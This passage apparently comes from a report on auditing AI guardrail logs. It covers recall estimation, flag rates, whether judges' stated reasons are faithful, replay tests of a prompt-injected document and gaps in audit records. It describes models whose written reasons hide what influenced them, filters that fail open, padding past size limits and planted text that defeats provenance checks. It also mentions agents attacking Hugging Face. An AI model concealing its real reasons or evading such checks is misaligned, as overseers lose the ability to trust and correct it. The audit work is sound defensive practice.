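All these methods need scores for interactions that nobody flagged, which a log of violations doesn't contain. If the deployer has kept the text, an auditor can produce scores by running a separate classifier over it. These scores may be better than the guardrail's own, because a different classifier might give a high score to violations that the guardrail classified as safe.

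### Using a second check

An auditor can also estimate recall directly with a second check. Suppose this check runs on the same 1,000,000 interactions, and reviewers confirm that 500 of its flags are real violations. If the guardrail flagged 450 of those 500, its estimated recall is 90%.

This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both respond to the same obvious wording, the second check will mostly find violations that the guardrail also finds. The guardrail could then catch 450 of those 500 and still catch only 60% of all violations.

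The second check should therefore work differently from the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared separate language models that read the conversation with a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. Both were scored on testers' attempts to get dangerous information from a model. Two separate language models' scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with those of either kind of language model, even though the probe was trained on similar data. This suggests that a probe could be a useful second check, but the test used known attacks and doesn't show how independent the errors would be on ordinary traffic.

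### Correcting the flag rate for known errors

If an auditor already knows a guardrail's recall and specificity, the flag rate can be converted into an estimate of how common violations are. Flags come from violations that the guardrail catches and harmless interactions that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = recall × violation rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − violation rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this into a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the epidemiologists who published it in 1978:

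violation rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is correct. But a tiny error in specificity changes the answer a lot.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|
| 99.55% | 0.16% |
| 99.50% | 0.10% |
| 99.45% | 0.04% |
| 99.40% | Below zero |

To measure specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, the auditor would need to test the guardrail on about 76,000 interactions known to be harmless, and few test sets are that large.

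The correction is much more stable when violations are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to a scan for security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents. The scanner flagged 26.1% of packages, and the corrected estimate was 26.5%.

With too few labels, a corrected estimate can be useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for one dataset were negative because the estimate of specificity depended on three labelled examples. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled examples for each of two conditions, and the corrected difference between them could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points. The correction is also unstable when recall and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge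 Estimation*, 2026).

The formula also assumes that error rates from the test apply to the traffic under audit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's error rates on 164 examples, applied them to 65,704, and acknowledges this limitation. For guardrails the assumption is often doubtful, because developers tend to measure recall on attacks they already know about. Dobi and colleagues reduce the problem by measuring their labeller's errors on samples from the same daily traffic. They normally publish the uncorrected rate, but correct it when the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate, or when its errors become large enough to look like a real trend.

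If a guardrail flags nothing, as with the ordering agent, the formula returns zero or less no matter how many violations occurred.

An auditor who can read the flags can make a better estimate by counting how many are real violations, which removes the uncertainty about specificity. In this case 900 are real. Dividing 900 by a recall of 90% gives 1,000 violations, and if recall is really 80%, the estimate rises only to 1,125. The auditor still can't use this estimate to check recall, because recall was one of the inputs.

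### Flag rates on live traffic

Published production figures mostly show how often a guardrail acts. They rarely include precision or recall on live traffic.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai.

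Cunningham and colleagues tested a newer system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They ran it in a shadow deployment, which is similar to detect-only mode, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. A probe checks every exchange and flags suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the traffic, for a second classifier to check. A log that counted every exchange the probe flagged as a violation would therefore contain about 110 times as many entries as a log of final refusals.

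The fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement, because the earlier figure is for conversations and the newer one is for queries. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused only 0.073%. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed much more compute.

The 0.05% flag rate puts a useful limit on false positives. Even if every flag was wrong, the system flagged only about 1 in 2,000 harmless queries. But precision could still be very low. At that rate, the system produces 500 flags per million queries. If 10 of those million queries were real attempts to get help with such weapons (an invented rate), at most 2% of the flags would be correct.

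The evidence that the system catches violations comes from paid testers, who made about 198,000 attempts to defeat it over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat deliberately, but it doesn't show what share of real users' violations the system catches.

An average can also hide heavy blocking of particular users. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's restrictions on developing competing AI models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). The rate for those organisations could be many times the average. Anthropic originally planned to apply the restrictions without telling users, so affected customers would have had no refusals to count. According to Fortune (2026), it later decided to make the restrictions visible and warned that false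 positives might increase as it refined the classifiers.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% because of its safeguards. The safeguards must have affected at least roughly a third of the questions, a far higher rate than most users would see.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that, as of September 2026, the company's false-positive rates were lowest for biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of competing models, but it does not give the rates. A deployer can instead measure precision on its own traffic. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advises customers to log blocked requests and look for patterns in the false positives. To estimate recall, the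 deployer would also have to sample the requests that passed.

### Reading a rise or fall in violations

Wei and colleagues point out that when a platform removes more hate speech, the cause could be more hate speech, more moderation or a change of policy. Growth in traffic can also raise the number of removals.

Suppose the guardrail in the example records 11,790 flags the next month, twice as many as before. The table shows three changes, each of which could explain the increase on its own.

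| Cause | Interactions | Real violations | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the traffic | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 15% |
| A stricter threshold that catches no extra violations | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 8% |
| More abuse | 1,000,000 | About 7,590 | 58% |

The auditor can rule out traffic as the cause of a rise in flags by dividing flags by interactions. Labelling a few hundred flags from each month will then help to identify the cause, since precision (the share of flags that are correct) falls if the threshold became stricter and rises if abuse increased.

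The number of flags also rises much less than abuse does. If real violations doubled to 2,000 and nothing else changed, flags would rise by only 15%, from 5,895 to 6,790, because most flags are false positives and their number would barely change. A manager watching the total could easily miss the doubling.

Pinterest checks a sudden rise in its estimates before trusting it. Dobi and colleagues explain that when violations are rare, labelling errors tend to push the estimate up, because there are many more harmless items to mislabel. The team first relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts. It also records which version of the policy and labelling instructions it used, and sometimes relabels older samples so the results stay comparable. An auditor can similarly run one version of a guardrail on samples from both months and have people label both samples under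 one version of the policy.

A policy change can permit uses that were previously recorded as violations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the change as roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The two figures measure different things, because interventions can also include correct blocks.

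A guardrail's violation count can fall sharply even when users ask the same questions, as Fable 5's biology safeguards show. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, then narrowed the rules and retrained the classifier in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced switches to a less capable model by about 85% in its testing. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more of them than before. The update reached Anthropic's own platform on 6 August and was due on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's later. Until then, a company using Fable 5 through both Anthropic and Amazon could have seen fewer biology violations on Anthropic's platform than on Amazon's, even if its staff asked the same questions on both.

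## Do the records explain why the model produced its output?

A violation record usually explains why the system acted as it did after the guardrail's verdict. It only partly explains the verdict, and it contains very little about why the model wrote the text.

In the invented bank case, a check redacted a builder's account number from the assistant's answer. Someone reading that record might ask three questions.

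- Why did the system redact the number? The score was above the check's threshold, and the check was set to enforce its verdicts. That is a complete answer.
- Why did the check conclude that the text was an account number? The record gives a position and a score. This may or may not be enough, depending on the kind of check.
- Why did the model quote the whole number when the customer had only asked why a payment failed? The record has no answer. The model might have copied the layout of the payment file or imitated an example in its system prompt.

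### From the verdict to the action

Ordinary software takes this step, so anyone who has the settings can work out the result. The explanation is incomplete when a provider doesn't disclose the settings. In the default fallback mode of the Claude API, for example, the category of a refusal determines which model answers instead. The response names that model, but Anthropic doesn't publish the routing for each model, so the deployer can see which model was chosen but not the rule for choosing it. A deployer who names its own fallback models has the rule in its own code.

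### From the content to the verdict

A reviewer can see exactly why a pattern-matching check flagged an answer, even if they think the pattern is too broad. If the check looks for eight digits in a row, for example, the reviewer can open the answer at the recorded position and see them.

Most guardrails output only a safety label, with no reason for it, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). The paper's guardrail, ARBITER, also marks the phrases that count as evidence for its verdict. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-GUARD, a guardrail trained with ARBITER as its teacher, which marks such phrases too. An engineer can test a marked phrase by deleting it and running the guardrail again. If the verdict stays the same, the phrase was not the only reason for it.

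Some classifiers come with a sentence of explanation, but it may only restate the category. The Claude API's example sentence about "cyber harm" doesn't point to any words in the request. A student who triggered the classifier while fixing a bug in her own code could receive a sentence that misdescribes her request. When a refusal fits none of the named categories, there is no explanation. Anthropic intends the wording, which may change, only for display to the user, so it is weak evidence of what the classifier responded to.

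Problems can start when a language model explains a permission rule in prose, even though the rule's written conditions should make it easy to explain. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) gave 20 models a request, a set of rules and the resulting denial, and asked each to write two to four sentences for the audit log. The rules came from seven systems, including access controls for software and eligibility rules for US benefits.

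In one case, a family applied for public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact alone makes a family ineligible. Gemma-4-12B's explanation was that the family's assets were too high, which was true. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be ineligible because of the home.

When a denial has several reasons, naming one is enough only if it shares a fact with all the others, so that changing that fact can remove them all. In six of the seven systems, at least 95% of denials with two or more reasons had no single reason that was enough. Of the 17,859 explanations that named at least one true reason in full, 37% would still have left the requester denied after following them.

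Larger models did better. The five most capable gave a sufficient explanation for 92% to 99% of the denials with several reasons, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest group. But even the top five averaged only 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Gemma-4-31B fell from 97% to 58% when it couldn't see the rules, so a deployer who asks one model to explain the decisions of a system it can't inspect may see a similar drop.

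Having another model check the explanations helped only when it was asked the right question. Three language-model judges rated whether the stated reasons were correct. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely separated sufficient explanations from insufficient ones. When Arunkumar asked GPT-6 Luna whether changing the named facts would get the request approved, it scored 0.97 at separating the two, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

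The study is a single-author preprint that used a language model to extract the reasons from each explanation. A person checked 200 of these extractions, and the person and the model agreed in 95% of cases on whether the explanation was sufficient. The main result follows from the logic of the rules, so it doesn't depend much on the choice of models.

A guardrail's rule engine should store every rule that would have blocked the call. If the record names only one, an engineer could relax that rule, replay the call and find it still blocked.

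### Are a judge's stated reasons the real ones?

Records from a language-model judge look the most informative because the judge can give a readable reason with every verdict. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what drove the decision. They can test this by changing an irrelevant detail in the prompt while keeping the judged text the same. If the verdict changes, that detail must have influenced it, and a faithful reason would mention the detail.

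Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The models judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, choosing the better text in each pair and giving a short reason. The researchers added false labels, such as a note that one text dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels.

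On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labelled 1950, although the answers were identical in both conditions. Labelling an answer as the work of an expert rather than an unknown source shifted the choice by 18 percentage points. None of the reasons that either judge gave mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

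*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with six judges and more kinds of label, including the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the effect of the date labels on the story pairs.

| Judge | Shift towards the "2025" story | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 points | 0% |
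| Qwen3-235B | 29 points | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 points | 1% |

On factual questions, two of the judges mentioned the labels more often. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. A reason that mentions an irrelevant detail can therefore alert a reviewer to a problem, but it doesn't mean that the judge has corrected for that detail.

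For GPT-4o on the stories, a shift of 16 points means the labels decided at least 16 of the 100 pairs. In many of the others, the label may have made no difference, and then the judge was right not to mention it. These numbers therefore don't show that most of the stated reasons were false. But an investigator can't tell from a single record whether the label decided the outcome.

The judges in these experiments are also fairly old models, and they were comparing the quality of two texts. A guardrail judge usually decides whether one text breaks a policy, so irrelevant details may matter less. But similar details appear in the content that guardrails inspect. Suppose a document contains the line "approved by the compliance team", and a judge lets it through with the reason "contains no personal data". The record would not show whether the line had influenced the verdict. To find out, an investigator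 would have to delete the line and run the judge again.

### The order of the reason and the verdict

Language models generate text in sequence, so a reason written after a verdict can't have produced that verdict. *The Silent Judge* prompts the judge for its verdict first and its reason second. A record should therefore show which the judge wrote first.

Making the judge write its evidence first can help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small open models as judges of paired summaries. In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so only the labels differed meaningfully. The judges saw the wrong labels first, then the correct ones. Judges that gave a verdict directly changed it after the correction in 76% to 85% of cases.

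The researchers then made each judge work in stages. The judge first wrote notes on each summary, with supporting quotations, and could not edit the notes afterwards. It then scored the summaries from the notes alone and gave its verdict last. Under this procedure, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed.

Simply telling the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency didn't have this effect, as 76% to 82% of verdicts still changed. It also made the judges more vulnerable to padding. When the researchers added redundant sentences to one summary, 48% to 70% of the explanations given with this instruction echoed the padding, for example by praising its detail, compared with 30% to 55% for direct verdicts and 15% to 26% for the staged procedure. The paper reports no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The staged procedure also led to more ties, which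 a guardrail can't return when it has to either allow or block.

### Guardrails that write out their reasoning

Some newer guardrails generate longer reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning could influence the verdict, but it doesn't always. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrail models that identify a harmful request in their reasoning and then label it safe. In other cases, the reasoning supports a harmless reading but the verdict is "unsafe".

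Either kind of contradiction is useful to an auditor, who can search the records for it without knowing which verdicts were right. But agreement between the reasoning and the verdict doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the verdict. To train their own guardrail, the researchers gave another model the correct answer to each example and had it write a justification. A guardrail that imitates these justifications may learn to produce a convincing argument for a verdict it would have reached anyway. The researchers knew this and added a second stage of training, which acts on the parts of the network involved in the reasoning and the verdict. This reduced the contradictions, but it doesn't show what caused any particular verdict.

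LR-GUARD reaches its verdict without writing down its reasoning, but can reconstruct a passage of reasoning later on request. The developers compared these passages with the ones its teacher model wrote, and the similarity in meaning ranged from 0.83 to 0.89, on a scale with a maximum of 1. This shows that LR-GUARD can write reasoning similar to its teacher's, but not that the reasoning describes LR-GUARD's own verdict. A record that contains such a passage should therefore mark it as a reconstruction and give the time it was generated.

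Written reasoning may also add little to accuracy. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), a small classifier that outputs only a label was about as accurate as a much larger guardrail that reasons first. The paper notes that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help. If the result holds, deployers will have good reason to choose the cheaper classifier, and their records will then contain a score but no explanation.

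### The model's own written reasoning

Many models also write intermediate reasoning before they answer a user or call a tool. If the deployer stores this reasoning, it can provide information that no guardrail record contains. In the contract example from the beginning, the reasoning might include a line such as "the contract asks me to forward the other files, so I'll do that next", which would give an investigator a strong lead and show which document to examine.

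The lack of such a line is much weaker evidence. In a 2025 experiment that Marioriyad and colleagues summarise, Chen and colleagues put the correct answer to a question into the prompt as a hint. Reasoning models often followed the hint, but their written reasoning rarely mentioned it. Turpin and colleagues found something similar in 2023 with earlier models, which gave plausible arguments for answers that a hidden cue had suggested. The 2026 results for judges and guardrails fit the same pattern, but they concern explanations of verdicts and can't show how often today's most capable assistants omit such influences.

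An investigator can therefore use written reasoning to find possible causes but shouldn't use it to rule any out. The supplier's contract could have triggered the email even if the reasoning never mentions it.

Deployers also have limited access to the model's reasoning. Anthropic lets them read a summary of a Claude model's reasoning. Asking the model to include its full reasoning in the answer can trigger the "reasoning_extraction" classifier, and so can a field called "reasoning" in the structured output or in a tool's input. A deployer who added such a field to improve its audit trace could cause refusals, and Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category. The documentation suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer or a summary of the actions taken. This text is easier to get, but the model writes it for a reader and may leave out factors that shaped the output.

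Even extensive reasoning can leave room for disagreement, as it did over the agents' motive for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### Replaying the model to test a cause

A trace can show that a document was in the prompt when the model produced its answer, but not that the document affected the answer. The survey of agent traces by Wang and colleagues distinguishes between what happened in a run, what influenced the result, and what evidence supports the result. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

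Replaying the model is a direct way to test what influenced its output. It uses the same method as the experiments on judges, which is to change one thing, keep everything else fixed and see whether the output changes.

Suppose a bank's assistant tells a customer to move her savings to a "safe account" at another firm, as fraudsters often do. Shortly before, the assistant had retrieved a document from a partner's website. An engineer restores the stored prompt, model version and settings, and replaces every live tool with its stored response so that the test can't send emails or move money. The engineer then runs the interaction 20 times with the document and 20 times without it. In this invented case, the prohibited advice appears in 14 of the runs with the document and 1 of the runs without it.

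If the document made no difference, a split this uneven in the expected direction would occur by chance in about 1 in 50,000 tests. So the document almost certainly made the advice more likely. The size of the effect is less certain because there were only 20 runs with the document and 20 without it. The 95% intervals for how often the advice appears are roughly 48% to 85% with the document and 1% to 24% without it.

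The engineer can also estimate whether the customer would have received the advice without the document. If the true rates are 70% with the document and 5% without it, then at least 65 of every 70 harmful answers given with the document, or about 93%, would not have occurred without it. At the least favourable ends of the two intervals, that minimum falls to about half.

The test doesn't show which part of the document mattered. The document might contain a hidden instruction, or it might discuss safe accounts and lead the model to mention them. Removing it also shortens the prompt, which could affect the output. The engineer should run a third set with only the suspicious sentence deleted, and perhaps a fourth with an unrelated document of the same length.

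A negative result can also mislead. If two retrieved documents both recommend the safe account, removing only one may not change the output, so each will look harmless when tested alone. Removing both together solves this problem, which is the same one as in the example of the family with too many assets and a home.

As with guardrails, a single replay proves little. With rates of 70% and 5%, running the case once each way would produce bad advice with the document and none without it only about two-thirds of the time. Engineers who host their own model can reduce the variation by fixing its random settings, but that isn't always possible with a provider's model. Arunkumar could not do this for the hosted models in the study and ran every prompt five times.

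A provider may also have changed the model since the incident, in which case the replay only shows how the current model responds to the document. If the advice appears in 14 of 20 runs, it's reasonable to suspect that the earlier version had the same weakness, but the replay doesn't prove it. If the advice never appears, the document could still have caused the original answer, because the provider may have since fixed the weakness.

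The fallback system in the Claude API can cause a less obvious error when an engineer tests a document's effect by deleting it, because later turns may go straight to the fallback model. The API identifies a conversation by a hash of its earlier content, and deleting the document changes that hash. Runs with the document could therefore go to the fallback model while runs without it go to the original one, and the engineer might attribute the difference between the models to the document. Turning off fallbacks for the test avoids this, and the engineer can confirm it by checking the model's name in every response.

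### Is a record of the process enough?

Even if nobody can fully explain a model's output, the records may still be good enough to hold someone responsible, because responsibility depends on what people did. Ojewale and colleagues argue that accountability requires identifiable people, a way to question them, and the possibility of consequences, all supported by records. They cite earlier work on accountable algorithms, including 2021 papers by Kroll and by Cobbe, Lee and Singh, for the idea that tracing an outcome to design choices and responsible parties makes accountability practical.

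In one of their scenarios, a hospital group uses an assistant to draft summaries of patients' visits. After several months, staff notice that some patients with abnormal test results had their follow-up appointments delayed, and that doctors had often used the assistant to write the notes. The proposed trail would show which version was live, which templates it used, who had approved it, and whether doctors had to review its drafts. If it also showed that managers had extended the tool to new departments without testing it there, they would be at fault for that regardless of why the model left out the follow-ups.

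The opposing view is that such records can make a system look understood when it isn't. The vendor and the hospital might both have followed every procedure, and the records would then contain two sets of proper approvals but no explanation for the delays. The written reasons in a log could make this worse, because an auditor who reads a thousand sensible explanations may become more confident than the evidence justifies. Marioriyad and colleagues warn that audits based on judges' stated reasons would greatly underestimate how much labels influence the verdicts.

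Ojewale and colleagues concede much of this. They write that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation", and that assigning responsibility still takes judgement, so they don't claim that a record of the process is enough. They could reply that the warning about stated reasons doesn't apply to version numbers and approvals, which aren't explanations of the model's output. Running a replay also requires those records, to identify which version and template to restore.

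A sceptic of process records could answer that a vendor may have retired the old model by the time anyone asks for a replay. Even a successful replay shows only which inputs changed the output, and the hospital would also want to know whether the fault could return in a different form.

Process records seem sufficient when someone has clearly neglected a duty. For example, OpenAI's staff can be criticized for letting the evaluation continue after the June alert, whatever the agents' motives were. The records are much less useful when everyone followed the rules and the dispute is over whose part of the system failed. In the hospital's case, the cause could be the notes the vendor trained the model on or a template the hospital wrote. If most of the missing follow-ups disappear when the hospital replays the same visits with an earlier template, it should fix its template. Otherwise, the vendor's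 model is the more likely source.

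## How can anyone know that the records are complete and unaltered?

A log can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. An auditor therefore has to check whether the system wrote a record every time it should have, and whether anyone has changed or removed records since. Counting can reveal many of the missing records and cryptography can reveal later changes, but neither shows that a record was accurate when the system wrote it.

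### Why records go missing

Some guardrails let requests through when a check can't finish. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering* (October 2024 version), a request to Azure's OpenAI service still completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The response has the normal success code, and only an error message in the filter results shows that the answer wasn't filtered. In the page's basic example, an answer that passes the filters comes back with no filtering details. A deployer who stores only the success code and the reason the answer ended would therefore have identical records for checked and unchecked answers.

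In other products, failing open is a setting. WSO2, which makes gateway software, calls it "Passthrough On Error" and leaves it off by default, so a failed call to the checking service returns an error to the application. An engineer might turn it on to keep a chatbot running during an outage, then forget to turn it off.

A well-designed log records these failures. BrowserStack's *Monitor guardrail decisions* describes a system that stores every decision as passed, redacted, blocked or "failed_open", which the dashboard displays as "Skipped". The system records one of eight reasons for each skipped check, including a timeout, missing login credentials and a payload that was too large. An attacker who knew the size limit might be able to avoid the check by padding a message.

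If the system never attempts to run a guardrail, the records contain no entry for that check. In Microsoft Foundry, checks on tool calls and tool responses work only if the tool supports them. As of April 2026, Microsoft listed eight tools that did. Three work on the web (Browser Automation and two Bing search tools), three retrieve a company's data (SharePoint Grounding, Azure AI Search and Fabric Data Agent), and two call other software (OpenAPI and Azure Functions). A company could set up a check for hidden instructions in tool responses, connect its agent to an unlisted tool, and still see the check in its settings even though it doesn't scan that tool's responses.

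Microsoft documents other gaps of this kind. A guardrail can include the groundedness check, but the check does nothing when a company applies that guardrail to an agent. The system doesn't cover prompts and completions processed by audio models such as Whisper. It also covers only agents built in Foundry's agent service, although a company can register other agents in the same control panel.

A log can also record the wrong guardrail if it copies the name from the deployment's settings. Microsoft lets developers specify a guardrail in a request's header, which overrides the deployment's usual guardrail for that request. Requests that contain images can't use this option and go through the default guardrail.

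Sampling is another common cause of missing records. Storing every trace is expensive, so many monitoring systems keep only some of them. If a system keeps a random 5% of traces and a guardrail fires 200 times, the log will contain about 10 of those violations. An auditor can multiply by 20 to estimate the total, but an investigator looking for one particular violation has a 95% chance of finding nothing. Some systems reduce this problem by keeping every trace that contains an error, but they may still miss a classifier refusal from the Claude API, because the API returns it as a successful response.

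Finally, a block may come from a layer whose records the deployer can't see. Yoshioka found that GPT-4.1 declined a harmless word even with every content filter turned off, so his own filters had no violation to record. If another company's classifier stopped the request, that company may have the only record of the decision.

### Reconciling the counts

The basic test for missing records, described earlier, is to compare the guardrail's log with an independent count of the traffic. That count can come from the gateway that receives requests or the servers behind the agent's tools, but not from the guardrail's own software. BrowserStack's dashboard, for example, counts the decisions its own software makes, so the total leaves out any request that bypasses it.

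Suppose a bank's policy requires one check on every user input, tool response and final output. These invented figures are for one day.

| Intervention point | Independent count | Completed checks | Skipped | No record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 40,000 | 39,880 | 120 | 0 |
| Tool response | 12,000 | 8,940 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Final output | 39,800 | 39,390 | 0 | 410 |

There are 200 fewer final outputs than user inputs because earlier checks stopped 200 requests. The auditor should confirm that the records contain 200 matching blocks. A request with no recorded block and no answer may have crashed, or another layer may have stopped it.

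About a quarter of the tool responses went unchecked, even though 96% of all required checks finished. The auditor can look for the cause by sorting the missing records by tool, time and software version. All 3,000 unchecked tool responses might come from a tool that the bank connected last week and that the guardrail doesn't support. The 410 missing output checks might all fall within 15 minutes when an engineer was installing an update.

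Matching totals are not enough, because errors can cancel out. If the software had checked 410 other answers twice, the log would have contained exactly 39,800 output checks, and the total would not have shown the gap. The auditor should therefore use trace identifiers to match individual requests to their output checks, then count how many requests have no check, one check or several.

Reconciliation shows only that the checks ran, not whether the entries contain the right information. Estimating how many violations the checks missed requires sampling the traffic that passed.

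### The Copilot audit gap

When a user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to summarise a company file, the audit log should show that Copilot read the file on the user's behalf. In July 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a security-training company, found that log entries sometimes lacked this information. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that the omission depended on how the user worded the request. An employee could have used this to read files without leaving the expected record, but Korman reports that the information could also go missing by accident.

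Korman reported the problem to Microsoft on 4 July. According to his article, Microsoft rated it "important", one level below "critical", and told him a full fix would be out on 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, because customers didn't need to install anything. On a call on 14 August, he writes, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers. He also writes that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Heise's *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft hadn't informed customers, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* also gives 17 August as the date of the fix.

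Microsoft's reason for not issuing a CVE makes sense for the software, which it could repair without its customers' help, though not for the logs. The fix changed what Copilot would record in future, but it couldn't show customers which earlier entries were incomplete. A company investigating who read a confidential file in June 2025 can't treat the lack of a Copilot entry as evidence that nobody used Copilot to read it, and it wouldn't know this if it had never heard about the problem.

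Counting entries might not have exposed the gap. Heise describes an empty log entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) places the gap in the payload of the audit events, which holds the details. If there was one entry for every interaction, the totals would have matched even though some entries didn't name a file.

A planted test is better at finding this kind of fault. Korman found the vulnerability by accident, when he triggered log entries to test a product and noticed that some didn't appear as expected. A deployer can do the same by sending known requests at random times, in varied wording, and checking every field of the resulting records. For a guardrail, some of these requests should contain violations and others should be harmless.

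### Missing approvals and timestamps

Incomplete records can also make an agent look as if it has broken a rule. For example, the monitor in the experiment mentioned earlier flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. That result, which Shah and Kathrotia cite, comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026). The study used MonPoly, an existing program, to check stored runs from public benchmarks against formal rules, without running an agent or language model.

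The five main rules required approval before an agent did something risky, such as deleting data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out or operating a device. In one run from STAC, a collection of recorded attacks, the agent searched a database, read an entry, went through a confirmation step and deleted the entry. The monitor did not flag the deletion because the confirmation came first. In another run, the agent exported data with no approval in the log, and the monitor flagged it.

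The 29.3% false alarm rate comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden instructions. The monitor flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs by GPT-4o (95% interval 22% to 38%) and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. False alarms were most common in the banking tasks, because a banking assistant often has good reason to move money. There, the monitor caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

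The traces also lack timestamps, but the missing approvals matter more here because these five rules accepted an approval from any earlier point in the run. Timestamps are necessary for stricter rules, such as one that accepts only approvals from the last 24 hours.

The figure comes from benchmark traces, so it doesn't predict how often such a monitor would be wrong on a company's own logs. Kekatos and colleagues found rates from 16.7% to 34.8% across the 22 sets of model runs in AgentDojo. They consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for human review but too imprecise for automatic blocking. The study does show that an auditor can't tell from such a trace whether nobody approved a payment or the software failed to record the approval.

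An attacker may also be able to fill in a missing field with false information. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that use the origin of data, such as the source of a payee's details. An attacker who planted one line of text where the agent would read it could defeat a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by tying each detail to the specific lookup that returned it, which caught as many attacks as before and flagged no more harmless runs. A guardrail's record should likewise take a document's source from the software that fetched it, because the document's own text may be false.

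### How a hash chain works

A hash chain can help reveal whether someone has changed a record after the system wrote it. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Changing even one character of the text changes the hash completely, and with a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash:

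hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value. The example below uses invented four-character hashes, while real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42, account number, redacted | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | 10:57, hidden-instruction check, timed out | 7a1c | e94b |
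| 3 | 11:05, card number, blocked | e94b | 30d2 |

To verify the chain, an auditor starts at entry 1, recomputes each hash and checks that it matches the stored one. The auditor also checks that each entry contains the hash of the previous entry.

Suppose someone changes "timed out" in entry 2 to "passed". The recomputed hash is now 5f08, which doesn't match the stored hash, e94b. The editor could replace the stored hash with 5f08, but entry 3 would still contain e94b as its previous hash, so the chain would break there instead.

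Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain. Entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7a1c, but entry 3 lists the previous hash as e94b. The auditor would know that something was missing or altered, but couldn't tell from the chain alone what entry 2 had contained.

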